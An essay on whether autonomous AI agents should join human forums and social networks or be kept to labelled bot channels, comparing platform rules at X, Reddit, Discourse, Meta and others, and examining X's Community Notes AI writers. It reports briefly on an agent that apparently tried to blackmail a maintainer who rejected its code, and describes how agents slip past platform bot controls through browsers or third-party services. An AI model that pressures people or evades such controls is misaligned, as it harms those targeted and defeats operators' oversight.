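# Should AI agents join human discussions or be kept to tool channels?

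## What it means to admit an agent or confine it

An autonomous agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions, such as posting a comment or proposing a change to a program, without a person approving each one. Agents can now hold accounts on forums, social networks and code-sharing sites. These sites developed as places for people to talk to each other, and their operators must decide whether agents may take part and with what rights. Some want to keep agents in marked channels where they can do only a few things. Others would let an agent's account do whatever a person's account can.

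On a support forum, an agent may reply to a question that nobody has answered. On 27 February 2026, the developer pranciskus (2026) offered a plugin that makes this easy on forums running Discourse, a popular forum program. It lets an agent search the forum, find topics with no staff reply and, optionally, post an answer or open a topic of its own.

The people in the thread then have to decide what to do about the reply. They can answer it, at the risk of arguing with an account that no person is reading. They can check it, which takes someone with time and knowledge of the subject. Or they can remove it, though they will sometimes be wrong about who wrote it. In *The future of forums is lies, I guess*, the moderator aphyr describes machine-written applications to join Mastodon, a network of independently run social sites, and sees no reliable way to refuse them "without also rejecting real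 human beings searching for community." People also disagree about whether to answer or ignore an agent. Slashdot's *Autonomous AI Agent Apparently Tries to Blackmail Maintainer Who Rejected Its Code* made widely known the case of an agent that turned on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who had rejected its code. One commenter in a discussion begun by japhyr thought a wise person would ignore such proposals.

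Within four minutes, the plugin drew a reaction from Bas van Leeuwen, a forum member, who asked that nobody let an agent post this way unless the post clearly said that an AI had written it. A few days later, Sam Saffron of Discourse reminded everyone of that forum's rule that AI systems and bots "must not create accounts or post content on this site". pranciskus then released a new version that, by default, adds a signature to each post disclosing that an AI wrote it. The new version also instructs the agent to fetch and follow a site's rules before writing anything. Both changes help with operators who mean well, but neither guarantees compliance, because an operator can edit the signature and a model can fail to follow an instruction.

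### Terms, and three things that look alike

The operator is the person or organisation that starts an agent and can stop it. A discussion space is a place built for people to talk and decide together, such as a forum, a comment thread, a Wikipedia article's talk page or a code review. A tool channel is a route made for software, usually through an API (application programming interface), the official way for one program to send requests to another. It comes with its own account type, limited permissions and a visible label showing that software runs the account.

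A site can host human discussions and also give agents a separate tool channel. LessWrong, a forum where much of the discussion is about AI, added an API to its editor in March 2026 that lets an agent work on an unpublished draft. The author controls the agent's access through the type of link they share. An edit link lets the agent insert and rewrite text, while a comment link lets it only leave notes and suggest changes, which the author accepts or rejects one at a time. Text from the model can be placed in a separate block labeled with the model's name. This access does not make the agent a participant in the forum's discussions.

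People often conflate arguments about agents with arguments about people who write with AI help and bots that follow fixed rules. A person who writes with AI help may get most of the wording from a model, but still chooses to post the result and can answer questions about it. Fixed-rule bots include spam filters and "whoishiring", an account that posts the regular hiring threads on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. These bots don't compose anything, so a moderator who approves a bot's rule has in effect approved every post that will follow from it.

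An autonomous agent lacks both safeguards. No person reads the post before it appears, and no one could have listed beforehand what the agent would write. Scientific American's *OpenClaw* contrasts such agents with voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa, which execute specific commands. An agent gets a goal, breaks it into steps, finds and installs the tools it needs, and tries to get past whatever blocks it. Posting in a forum may be one of those steps, whether or not the operator had forums in mind.

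Sites draw these lines in different places. The Hacker News guidelines tell users not to post "generated comments or AI-edited comments", which covers people who write with AI as well as agents. PPC Land (2026) reports that Reddit wants a human account behind the content but does not ask site-wide whether that human used AI. LessWrong includes agents in its policy for AI-assisted writers. An agent may type the text and submit it, but a person must put substantial effort into the content and vouch for it, and the primary author must be an existing human account.

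The line between admitting an agent and confining it is blurred, because someone who pastes a model's answer into a thread without reading it gives other readers little more than an agent would. The remaining differences are that moderators have a person to warn or suspend, and that a person pasting answers by hand can post only so many in a day.

### Five arrangements and four permissions

Most proposals for how sites should treat agents fall near one of five points on a scale, though the cut-offs are a matter of convenience.

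The most restrictive sites ban agents outright and refuse their requests wherever they can recognise them. The next level is read-only access, which lets an agent fetch and search pages but not write anything. Many rules that people call bans are read-only rules. The sentence Saffron quoted forbids accounts and posts, but it appears in a file addressed to AI systems, which makes sense only if they are going to read it. The Hacker News rule is also about what appears on the page. Its moderator dang wrote that the site had never allowed generated comments or bots, with "whoishiring" as the exception.

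In the middle of the scale, an agent may reply only after a person mentions or quotes it, so someone in the conversation has always asked for what it writes. One reader of the plugin thread wanted roughly this for a private forum, with people calling agents by name in a discussion and giving them tasks.

Under the fourth arrangement, an agent posts under a label that identifies it as an agent. It can speak unasked, but only in certain ways or places. The forum r/ClaudeAI on Reddit has an official bot that summarises long threads and updates the summary as comments come in. Two users praised that bot in *Don't post generated/AI-edited comments. HN is for conversation between humans*, a discussion usefulposter started on Hacker News, while debating a rule that would keep similar bots off their own site. They apparently had little objection to software that did one known job under its own name.

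At the open end, an agent is a full member whose account can start threads, reply unasked, vote and build a reputation, just as a person's can. The clearest examples are places made for agents. Rheingold (2026) pointed to 1F916, a public forum "whose citizens are AI agents", where a cryptographic key replaces an account and people may also post by hand. Full membership is rarer in spaces built for people, and LessWrong's policy is cautious. An agent may publish there without a human collaborator only if it holds information that is not widely known and has good reason to believe that publishing it would substantially improve humanity's prospects.

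That exception lets an agent publish a whole post, though ordinarily it may not post a one-line comment by itself. The exception does not fit anywhere on the scale because the scale combines four permissions that a site can grant or withhold separately.

| Arrangement | Read | Reply | Start a conversation | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banned | No | No | No | No |
| Read only | Yes | No | No | No |
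| Speaks when summoned | Yes | Only when a person mentions or quotes it | No | No |
| Labelled, with limited rights | Yes | Yes, within set limits | Sometimes | Usually not |
| Full member | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Reading a single page is mostly harmless, but an agent can read everything a person has ever posted under one name and match it with what they posted elsewhere. Shambaugh asked how many people have open social media accounts and reused usernames, with "no idea that AI could connect those dots".

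An agent's reply takes some attention from people who are already talking, whether the reply is good or bad. If someone summoned the agent, at least one of them wanted to give it that attention. Starting a conversation affects more people, since it changes what the forum talks about and puts the agent's choice of subject before people who had not opened any thread. A site might sensibly allow replies but not new conversations, or allow both in only one part of the forum. Another user of the Discourse plugin asked for a similarly narrow permission that would let an agent edit existing posts, but only in chosen categories.

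Voting differs from the other three because other readers generally cannot see who voted. People can discount a labelled comment or argue with it, but they see votes only as a total, which decides what everyone sees first. According to MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By AI Stealth Marketing In Brand Citation Race* (2026), Reddit removes nearly 2 million fake votes a day. Those votes need not come from autonomous agents, since simple scripts can cast them, but they still give a site reason to decide about voting separately, even if it lets agents write.

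The question of whether agents should be "in or out" is therefore too coarse. Two people who would both admit agents may disagree about three out of four permissions, and someone who would keep agents out may not object to a bot that summarises threads.

### What each side wants

Those who favour confinement want readers to be able to assume that the other party is a person unless a label shows otherwise. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, took this position on 25 March 2026 in a post titled "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)", which announced a label for permitted bots. The post says the aim is that "you know when you're talking to a person and when you're not" (quoted in Biometric Update, *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods*). Accounts that behave suspiciously may have to verify that a person is behind them, without necessarily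 revealing who that person is. Nikita Bier, head of product at X, put the position more bluntly in July 2026, after the company removed 42,000 accounts that were using chatbots to automate replies. Bier wrote that X's core value is "providing an authentic pulse on humanity" and that software that engages users "without a human in the loop runs counter to our mission" (quoted in Search Engine Journal, *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time*).

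Confinement in this sense still allows some automation. About a month after the removals, X opened an official route for companies to build automated accounts that answer customers (Hutchinson, 2026, *X launches API for business chatbot accounts*). Similarly, Discourse's staff support AI tools that help administrators run a forum, but are "not enthusiastic" about agents acting as though they were real users with no administrator involved.

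Those who favour membership want a site to judge work by its quality, regardless of who or what produced it. A comment posted against the Hacker News rule, *Opposing the Ban on AI-Generated/Edited Comments on HN*, holds that a comment's value lies in its content and that it is a fallacy to dismiss a good one because of its source. It compares AI assistance with search engines, spell-checkers and a friend who proofreads. These are all forms of help for a human writer, so extending the argument to autonomous agents requires the further claim that a contribution is worth no less when no person is behind it. Some people accept that claim. In the discussion of LessWrong's March 2026 rules, one commenter proposed that the site set up agents as "first class named authors" who would earn karma, the site's reputation points, by posting alone. Readers could then use an agent's record to decide whether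 to trust it.

A few people want agents admitted as members for the agents' own sake. One reader of LessWrong's earlier policy objected that it let an agent publish alone only for humanity's benefit, and asked that agents also be free to speak about their own welfare. This objection concerns what a site might owe an agent, so findings about the quality of agents' comments would not settle it.

### Why the question became pressing in 2026

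O'Reilly recalls that AutoGPT, an earlier autonomous agent program, drew similar excitement in April 2023 until people found that its agents got stuck in loops, made things up and ran up large bills. These agents posed little threat to forums because they seldom finished their tasks.

OpenClaw, a free, open-source agent by the developer Peter Steinberger, changed this. IBM's *OpenClaw, Moltbook and the future of AI agents* describes it as running on the user's own hardware and connecting to everyday apps such as WhatsApp, Slack and Discord. It has no model of its own and works with those of companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

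It took off in late January 2026, at one point gaining 25,000 stars (users' bookmarks) in a day on the code-hosting site GitHub. By mid-February Steinberger had joined OpenAI and the project was moving to a foundation. Some researchers cited by iAfrica attributed its appeal more to accessibility than to technical novelty. Accessibility was what mattered for discussion spaces, because an individual with a computer and access to a model could now run an agent around the clock, on an account that looked like anyone else's.

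OpenClaw's design also leaves people with no obvious place to complain. Fortune (2026) describes its architecture as "local-first", meaning that people run their assistants on their own machines. In a passage carried by Slashdot, Shambaugh wrote that these agents run on free software already on hundreds of thousands of personal computers, and that no central actor can shut them down. Whoever deployed an agent is responsible for it in theory, Shambaugh wrote, but in practice it is impossible to find out whose computer it runs on. "Impossible" may be too strong for a site's owners, who can see connection records and sign-up details, but it is about right for the other people in a thread, who see only a username and some text.

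Sites have mostly responded to agents with defences designed against spam, which don't take into account whether an agent is willing to identify itself. In September 2026 the security writer Schneier published a message in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* from a sender that claimed to be an autonomous agent under orders never to deny being one. The sender said it had tried to open accounts on many sites and had declared in the first line of each post that it was an AI, but that this made no difference to whether they blocked it. "There is no channel for a bot that wants to be labelled," it wrote. Schneier acknowledged that a person might have written the message. The merit of the complaint doesn't depend on who wrote it, but it overstates the problem, since Reddit had announced a label for permitted bots that March.

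## How a labelled channel for bots is built

Operators can get a label for their bots on X, whose owner has published unusually detailed terms for automated accounts. Operators accept some of these terms in writing, and X's software enforces others by refusing requests. These refusals stop everyone who uses the channel, including an agent that has misread its instructions, while the written terms restrain only operators who read them and would mind losing their account.

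### One agent's path through X

Suppose a local history society wants an agent on X that answers questions about old photographs of its town. The society first applies for a developer account. X's *Developer Policy* requires every new developer to describe their intended use in writing. That description is binding, so the society must tell X and wait for approval before the agent does anything substantially different. The society may register one application for this purpose, plus clearly marked copies for development and testing.

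This procedure suits a bot that posts the weather better than it suits an autonomous agent, because the society can state what the agent is for but not everything it will do. For example, a question about a photograph may turn into an argument about who demolished the building, and the agent will respond to that too. Other parts of the channel therefore have to limit the agent's conduct.

X then issues keys, which the society must keep private. To publish anything, the agent also needs a token from the account it will post from, and the token carries a list of permissions called scopes. X's *Create or Edit Post*, the technical reference for the request that publishes a post, lists three required scopes: reading posts, writing posts and reading user profiles. With only those scopes, the agent cannot send a private message or like a post, whatever the model outputs. The request also accepts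 an older kind of token, whose permissions X's *変更履歴*, the Japanese edition of its developer changelog, describes as all or nothing. An operator who uses the older token loses this protection. An agent logged in to the ordinary website is not limited by scopes and can press any button a person can.

X's *Developer Guidelines* require the society to switch on an "Automated" label, state in the account's bio that it is a bot and who runs it, and link it to an account that a person manages. According to X's *About automated account labels*, switching on the label also creates this link and shows readers which account manages the bot. Anyone who dislikes an answer from the agent therefore has somebody to write to, but the link leads only to another X account, which may use a pseudonym.

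X's guidelines require the label on every automated account that uses the API, but elsewhere X describes automated labels as "currently in testing". If some operators still cannot get the label, they have to rely on the line in the bio to show that the account is automated.

The society needs one more permission because a language model writes the agent's answers. X's *Automation rules*, updated in April 2026, require "prior written and explicit approval from X" for any AI reply bot. A bot that sends fixed replies does not need this approval, though it must follow the other rules. Under the guidelines, unapproved AI replies break the rules even if they are helpful, so X does not judge replies by their content alone. Neither document gives the criteria for approval, so the society can't know in advance whether X is likely to approve a small bot about photographs.

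Once approved, the agent may read, search and post on its own timeline. It may reply to a person who engaged with it first, but only once per interaction, so a conversation lasts only as long as the person keeps writing. It may send private messages only to people who have written to it, and it must stop when someone tells it to. It may repost for information or entertainment. It may not like posts on its own initiative, because X wants a person to start each like. (A separate API, with its own approval process, serves AI programs that draft notes on other people's posts.)

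This gives the agent more freedom to start a conversation than to join one. That would be odd on a forum, where a new topic takes more people's attention than a reply, but it makes sense on X. A new post there goes mainly to the account's followers and to whoever the recommendation system picks, whereas a reply appears under someone else's post, in front of that person's readers.

The written rules also cover what an agent does with what it reads. They prohibit profiling people without their consent and inferring their health, politics or religion. An operator may match an account to a person outside X only with consent, or from public data and details the person has supplied, and "never" if the match would surprise them. An agent that pieced together a volunteer's old posts to attack the volunteer would probably break several of these rules. X reserves the right to audit a developer once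 a year, but it has little means of noticing such a breach because the inference happens after the text has left the site.

Rate limits vary with the type of request and the plan, and since 20 April 2026 X has also charged smaller developers new prices for each action. According to X's changelog, an account pays a tenth of a cent to read one of its own mentions and one cent to answer a post whose author has called on it. The society would pay about $11 to read and answer 1,000 questions. An ordinary post costs 1.5 cents and a post with a link costs 20 cents, so 1,000 posts with links would cost $200. The surcharge most affects accounts that post to send readers to another site, including many advertisers and a history society that wants to link to its archive.

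If the agent misbehaves, X can hide the account's posts from search, suspend the account, or withdraw the developer's access temporarily or permanently. The society then has ten business days to delete all the data it has collected from X. Without access, the agent still runs on the society's computer but can no longer post through the API. A site can't control thousands of private machines, so being able to cut off an agent's posting this way is the main practical attraction of a tool channel.

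### Replies only when summoned

On 23 February 2026, X began enforcing one of its written rules in software. Its API now blocks a reply unless the author of the original post has mentioned the replying account or quoted one of its posts (Roboin, *X cracks down on engagement-farming AI slop with API reply limits*, 2026). X calls such an account "summoned". An account can still comment under its own posts.

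The written rule is looser and accepts any clear sign that a person wants to hear from the bot, such as reposting something that promised an automatic response. Software can't judge intentions well, but it can easily detect a mention or a quotation. As a result, when someone posts an old photograph and asks whether anybody knows the street, the society's agent must not reply until somebody tags it, even if it can identify the street.

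X's campaign against bots, which Nikita Bier of X called "Operation Kill the bots", targeted crude automation. The technology writer Cubbins describes repetitive automated replies that used to appear within seconds under popular posts, along with cryptocurrency spam and fake Elon Musk accounts. Bier described the campaign's first step as closing "the front door".

The check applies to X's self-serve plans, which are the older Free, Basic and Pro subscriptions and the newer pay-per-request plan. Enterprise customers are exempt, and Cubbins adds that Public Utility apps, which get free extended access from X, are exempt too. Duong (2026) explains in *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model* that self-serve access is for hobbyists, prototypes and applications with few users, and that commercial users must buy an Enterprise plan.

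The exemption mostly benefits X's larger customers. The written rules against unsolicited replies still apply to them, but they skip the software check, so X relies on their promise to comply. X might answer that it has a contract with each of these companies and knows whom to call. There may also be a more practical reason for the exemption. Without it, companies whose staff answer the public through publishing tools would be blocked even when a person writes the reply. Users of one such tool, Ordinal, already have this problem. In the help article *Why can't I choose my X account to leave a comment from?*, Delgado tells them that they can no longer comment through the tool unless their account wrote the post or its author tagged them. Many of them presumably write their own comments, but the check blocks them too, because the API receives only the text and no indication of whether a person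 typed it.

In April X removed follows, likes and quote posts from all self-serve plans. Quote posts had been an obvious way around the February rule, because an agent that could not reply to a stranger could still quote the stranger's post and comment above it. Removing likes technically blocked small developers from automatic liking, which X's written rules already banned. In June X added a way to publish Articles, its format for long posts, through the API. Agents may therefore publish long posts to their own followers, though they still may not reply uninvited to other people's posts.

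Cubbins predicted that scripts for spamming replies would "completely fail", but about five months later, in July, X removed chatbot reply accounts en masse. If their replies were uninvited, the accounts had either an exempt plan or, more likely, some route outside the API, because a self-serve plan working as intended would have blocked them. The February rule may still have reduced spam replies a good deal. Outsiders would find this hard to check, because X forbids developers to use the API to measure spam on the site, or to publish findings about rule-breaking, without its written permission. Researchers with access under the European Union's Digital Services Act have a separate procedure.

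### How other sites divide the permissions

Reddit relies less than X on operators to identify themselves. Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026) describes two versions of Reddit's [App] label. Programs built on Reddit's own developer platform show "Developer Platform App", and other permitted automated accounts show "App". Developers can register for the label, but Reddit also looks for automated accounts and notifies their owners. It offered a possible payment to developers who registered by the end of June and moved their programs to its platform. Individual communities still set their own standards for AI-generated content. Reddit's API rules have long allowed a program to submit a vote that a person has chosen, but not to decide how to vote.

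On Discourse, the forum's administrator sets up the agent, so the operator and the host are the same. Discourse's *AI бот*, a guide for administrators, describes four switches for each agent, which control whether people may send it private messages, mention it in a topic, message it directly in chat, or mention it in a chat channel. The guide marks only the first as on by default. All four let a person call on the agent, so an agent set up this way mostly speaks when someone calls on it. The administrator can also restrict it to certain groups of members and require a person's approval before it takes certain actions.

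The same agent can hold powers that few human members have. Discourse lists tools for closing and deleting topics, editing and moving posts, slowing down a discussion and granting badges. An administrator could therefore run an agent that speaks only when asked but can delete an entire conversation. The four permissions to read, reply, start a conversation and vote don't cover these powers, so a forum that adopts a summoned-only rule should decide separately whether to grant them.

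Discord and Telegram treat a bot as a distinct kind of account. On Discord, a developer registers an application and gets a bot user and a secret token. The bot can't enter a community until someone who manages that community invites it and grants it a set of permissions. A tag appears next to its name. Discord forbids people to automate their ordinary accounts. On Telegram, a developer creates a bot by messaging an official account called BotFather, and the bot's username normally ends in "bot". The bot can't start a private conversation with a stranger. In groups, by default, it receives only commands and replies meant for it, so it can't use the rest of the conversation to build profiles of the people there. Most discussion sites don't limit what a bot can read in this way.

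Mastodon and Bluesky leave more to the operator's honesty. On Mastodon, anyone can tick a box in their profile settings to mark an account as automated. The account keeps the abilities it had before, and the moderators of each server decide which bots to tolerate. On Bluesky, the operator can add a bot label to the account, and the network's guidance asks bots to like, repost or reply only when a person has tagged them. Both networks let people run their own compatible servers and software, so neither has a single gate at which to refuse unasked replies. (GitHub also has separate account types for software, and Wikipedia's volunteers approve bots task by task.)

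On 31 August 2026, Instagram renamed its "AI creator" label "AI generated profile" and began limiting the reach of unlabelled profiles that feature an AI-generated person. Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram updates tags for AI profiles*, quotes the company's explanation that people dislike following a profile that seems human and finding out later that it isn't. When Instagram launched the label in May, it promised that labelling a profile would not affect how widely its posts spread. By August, according to MediaPost's *Instagram Limits Reach For Creator Profiles Without 'AI-Generated' Label*, leaving the label off made a profile's content "non-recommendable", which also reduces what the profile can earn.

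Facebook followed on 2 December with a broader rule, described in *Facebook expands AI disclosures* (Hutchinson, 2026). If Meta, which owns both sites, detects realistic AI-generated images, video or sound without a label, it stops recommending the post and tells the creator, who can add the label or ask for a review. Meta restricts the whole profile or Page after repeated failures. Pages built around an AI-generated person must carry the tag "AI-generated Page" or lose reach.

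Reduced reach is a mild penalty, which is sensible when detection makes mistakes. If Meta wrongly flags a photographer, they keep their account and followers during the review. The penalty is probably weaker against accounts that comment under other people's posts or send private messages, since neither activity depends much on recommendations. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, doubts that Meta will enforce the rule effectively, given how many fake veterans and faith healers are already on its sites.

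Meta's labels describe what appears in pictures and recordings, not who runs the account. A person who manually posts images of a model who doesn't exist must use the label, but an agent that writes comments all day for a real shop, with real photographs, doesn't have to. Readers therefore can't tell from the label whether a person will read their reply.

| Site and route | Read | Reply | Start a conversation | Vote or like |
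|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, self-serve plans | Yes | Only if the author mentions or quotes it | Yes | No |
| X, Enterprise | Yes | After the person engages, by written rule only | Yes | Only when a person starts it |
| Reddit, [App] account | Yes | Yes, if the community allows it | Yes, if the community allows it | Only to pass on a person's vote |
| Discourse, built-in agent | Yes | When a person mentions or messages it | No standard tool | No standard tool |
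| Discord bot | As the community permits | As the community permits | As the community permits | No votes that rank posts |
| Telegram bot | In groups, only what people address to it, by default | Yes | Not in private | No votes that rank posts |
| Mastodon, automated account | Yes | As the server permits | As the server permits | As the server permits |
| Bluesky, labelled bot | Yes | When tagged, by guidance only | Yes | When tagged, by guidance only |
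| Instagram and Facebook, AI persona | Label makes no difference | Label makes no difference | Label makes no difference | Label makes no difference |

### Where the design breaks

An agent that drives a web browser bypasses the channel. It uses the site as its operator would, so the channel's scopes, prices and check for a summons don't apply to it. X's guidelines say that any automation outside the API will lead to permanent suspension, though its *Automation rules* say only that it "may". Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, wrote in a post quoted by Social Media Today that an account showing signs of automation "(hi, web agents)" may have to confirm that there is a person behind it. Passing this check doesn't prove that a person is writing the posts, because an operator can complete it and then hand the browser back to the agent.

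The channel's conditions make it more attractive to run an agent through a browser instead. The history society has to apply, wait, label its agent, pay for each post and leave most questions unanswered. A neighbour who runs OpenClaw in a browser pays X nothing, shows no label and can reply to anyone until X notices. Each restriction X adds to the API increases the browser's advantage unless X also gets better at finding agents outside the API.

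The threat of suspension is also more serious for legitimate users than for spammers. Bier attributed almost all spam on X to money, and described the reply bots removed in July as a way to grow accounts and win paid promotions from AI companies (Search Engine Journal). A spammer can treat a lost account as a business expense, but the society could lose years of contact with its members.

Operators can also reach X through other services. OpenTweet (2026) offers to connect an agent to a customer's X account and publish posts from it, and the customer doesn't need a developer account. X can still act against the account or against OpenTweet. But the customer never has to tell X what the agent is for, even though the registration step was meant to get that information from operators.

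OpenTweet's customers may also share an account with an agent. X allows a program to act through a person's account if the owner knows what kinds of action it will take and has expressly agreed to them. Authorising the app to access the account is not enough. The owner can withdraw consent at any time and remains responsible for what the account does. These rules protect the owner but give other people no way to tell which posts came from the agent. The label doesn't solve this, because X defines a labelled account as one that is "not human-run", which is wrong for an account that a person also posts from. If the account is left unlabelled, readers may assume the person wrote the agent's posts.

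X's rules are also unclear about whether such an agent may post by itself. The *Developer Policy* requires any service through which people publish to show them "exactly what will be published" beforehand. Taken literally, this rules out an agent whose owner doesn't see each post first. The *Automation rules*, however, seem to require only consent to a type of action. Reddit handles this better by encouraging people to keep automation and personal use on separate accounts, because a label on an account can only be accurate if everything on the account comes from the same kind of author. An agent with its own account starts with no history or reputation, which seems fair, since it hasn't earned either.

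Even an accurate label may go unseen if it appears only on a profile, because people in a thread read posts and seldom open the profile behind each one. On X, the label appears on the profile and "may also appear" on posts. X's API has a field for marking a post's media as AI-made but none for marking its text, so an agent that discloses itself in a reply has to do so in the text. Reports about Reddit conflict. Help Net Security says that from 31 March 2026 labels appear on an app's profile instead of its content, which would make apps harder to spot in a thread. Social Media Today describes the label as part of the username, visible in comment threads.

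Instagram puts its label both on the profile and beside the account name on each post, according to Lindsey Gamble's *Instagram Updates Its AI-Generated Profile Label and Limits Recommendations for Undisclosed Profiles*. That placement is the most useful of the three for someone who reads only the post. But in the version launched in May, according to WeRSM, a post that carried the "AI info" tag for generated content showed that tag instead of the account label. A reader would learn that AI was involved in the picture but might still think the person in it was real.

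### Owners with an AI of their own

The company that runs a channel often sells an AI that competes with the bots applying to use the channel. X's rules forbid developers to train models on its data, with an exception for Grok, the chatbot from its sister company xAI. In February 2026, X began giving developers credit for Grok's API worth up to 20% of what they spend on X's API. Other companies need X's approval to run an AI reply bot, while people can already tag Grok in a thread and get an answer.

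None of this shows that X wrote its rules to help Grok. Under the summoned-reply rule, other bots must wait for a mention, which is how people usually bring Grok into a thread. The exception for training data is harder to defend as equal treatment, because the reason for protecting people's posts from a rival's model applies to X's own model too. X's approval process for reply bots falls between the two. It could be an honest check on quality, but without published criteria, a rejected company can't tell whether X objected to its bot or to the competition.

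*EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026) reports that the European Commission began examining new terms for WhatsApp's business customers in 2025, concerned that they shut out other companies' AI assistants and left people with only Meta's. Meta then offered to admit its rivals for a fee, which Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, called "not economically sustainable for competitors". On 9 June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access while the investigation continues. The Straits Times (2026), in *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free*, gives the deadline as five working days.

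The order runs until June 2029 or the end of the investigation, and ignoring it could cost Meta up to 10% of its annual revenue. Meta said it would appeal. It called the order "regulatory overreach" and objected that OpenAI and other very large companies would get a service for free that many European businesses pay for. The complaint about who pays is reasonable, but it doesn't justify making Meta's own assistant the only one available.

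The Commission has since published its full decision, and MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* summarises its response to Meta's defence. Meta had argued that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified excluding them, and that its fees had given them meaningful access again. The Commission rejected all three arguments and ordered Meta to restore the earlier conditions, including free "service messages", WhatsApp's term for replies to a person who has written first.

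Those replies are close to what X allows a summoned bot to post. A person who opens a chat with a rival's assistant has asked for its replies, and nobody else has to read them. The usual reasons for confining agents, such as unwanted replies and wasted attention, therefore give little support to a ban on such chats. Those reasons would be stronger if an assistant were to post in a group without being asked.

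## Community Notes, where agents write and people vote

X lets some agents write under a stranger's post without the author's invitation if enough people vote for the text first. The agents do this through Community Notes, X's fact-checking programme, in which volunteers propose short, sourced corrections to posts they consider misleading. Agents have written notes since September 2025, but only people may rate notes. X publishes the notes, the ratings and the scoring code, so outsiders can study this tool channel much more closely than the rest of X's rules for bots.

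### How a draft becomes a visible note

Any volunteer can propose a note on any post. Other volunteers rate the draft as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and the public sees it only if its score passes a threshold. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the programme, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that a note generally needs at least ten ratings to appear and five to fail. Most drafts do neither and remain marked "Needs More Ratings".

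A majority of helpful ratings is not enough. X codes the three ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0, and its program looks for the numbers that best explain all of them together. The explainer *Community Notes by X* describes each rating as a sum of four terms:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n)

The first term, μ, is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful, and i_u is how lenient this particular rater is. The product at the end is large when the rater's outlook (f_u) matches the note's slant (f_n). The note's score is i_n, the approval that the other terms can't explain. The program infers each rater's outlook from past ratings without being told who is on the left or right, though Li and Bakker (2026) point out in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that the result lines up closely with political ideology.

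Suppose μ is 0.3, all raters are equally lenient (i_u = 0), and each has an outlook of −1 (left) or +1 (right). Two notes each receive eight helpful ratings and two not helpful. On note A, the eight helpful ratings come from the left and the other two from the right. A slant of −0.5 and a score of 0.2 fit these ratings exactly, since 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 for the left and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 for the right. On note B, each side has five raters, four of whom rate it helpful. Both sides average 0.8, so the slant is zero and the score is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. With a threshold of 0.4, X would show only note B, although a simple vote would tie them.

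The program also pulls every score towards zero with a fixed penalty, which matters less as ratings accumulate. If the penalty counts as much as four ratings (a figure chosen for illustration, like the threshold), note B scores 10 × 0.5 ÷ 14, or about 0.36, and stays hidden. With fifty ratings in the same proportions, it scores 0.46 and appears. A note that arrives late and draws few ratings is therefore at a disadvantage, even if its readers like it just as much.

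This scoring makes it hard for one political camp to push its own notes through, but it also holds back accurate notes on subjects where the camps disagree about the facts. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes a false claim that officials had rigged the count against Spencer Pratt in the Los Angeles mayoral election. The Associated Press, the state's governor and law enforcement all disputed the claim, and both people and AI programs proposed notes, but none passed. *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that before the November 2026 midterms, the monitoring company NewsGuard found no visible note on 93.1% of the false election claims it examined.

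### What an AI writer may and may not do

X's AI Note Writer API lets a program fetch posts that users have flagged, test a draft against a scoring model, submit a note, delete one, and follow the ratings. The API can't be used to rate notes. An operator can therefore submit many notes but can't vote for them, unless they also control accounts that pass as ordinary volunteers.

A new agent starts by writing practice notes that no volunteer sees. Of its latest 50, X requires at least 95% to have working links and at least 98% to pass an abuse filter. Enough of them must also pass a check by ClaimOpinion, a model that predicts whether raters will find that a note addresses the post's claim without giving an opinion. By June 2026, 65 accounts had started writing practice notes, 32 had gone on to submit notes for rating, and 19 were still active.

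After that, X sets a program's daily limit according to its record. X calculates a rate by subtracting the notes that raters rejected from those they approved and dividing by the total, leaving out recent notes that very few people rated. A program with 20 approvals and 5 rejections in 100 counted notes has a rate of 15% and may submit up to 200 notes a day. At 10% it may submit only 50, and at 20% it reaches the maximum of 500. If raters rejected eight of the last ten notes that received a verdict, the limit drops to a few notes a day. These limits depend on what an agent has written, so they suit an autonomous agent better than the statement of purpose that X asks of ordinary bots.

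AI writers can write notes only for posts on X's lists, while people can write them for any post. The shortest list has about 430 posts a day, each with several explicit requests for a note. The longest, open only to AI writers with a good record, has about 24,400, and a post can be included because one user replied to ask Grok, X's chatbot, whether it was true. So someone has always expressed doubt about a post before an AI writer responds, but that person is rarely the post's author and may have wanted an answer from Grok instead of a public note.

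The API also doesn't let AI writers submit notes that mark a post as not misleading. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the US think tank R Street, found that people did so in 17.6% of their notes.

Raters see purple text that identifies an AI-written note. According to Miller and colleagues, this label appears on the rating form and the note's detail page, so someone who reads only the correction under a post may miss it. Because raters know that a machine wrote the note, some may judge it more kindly or more harshly.

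Draft notes can spread outside Community Notes before voting ends. In November 2025, Columbia Journalism Review traced a mistaken note about the "No Kings" protests to an AI writer called Zesty Walnut Grackle. Raters never approved the note, but a screenshot of it circulated and appeared in a senator's post. The vote determines which notes X displays under a post, but it doesn't stop volunteers from copying the drafts they see.

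### How AI notes compare with people's

The best evidence on quality comes from Li and Bakker, who built an AI writer and ran it from November 2025 to January 2026. Grok gathered evidence on each flagged post, including from X itself. GPT-5-mini then drafted the notes, skipping 29% of posts as unlikely to mislead anyone and another 6.9% for lack of evidence. The writer published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and Li and Bakker compared them with 1,332 notes that people wrote on the same set of posts. In all, 42,521 raters gave these notes 108,169 ratings.

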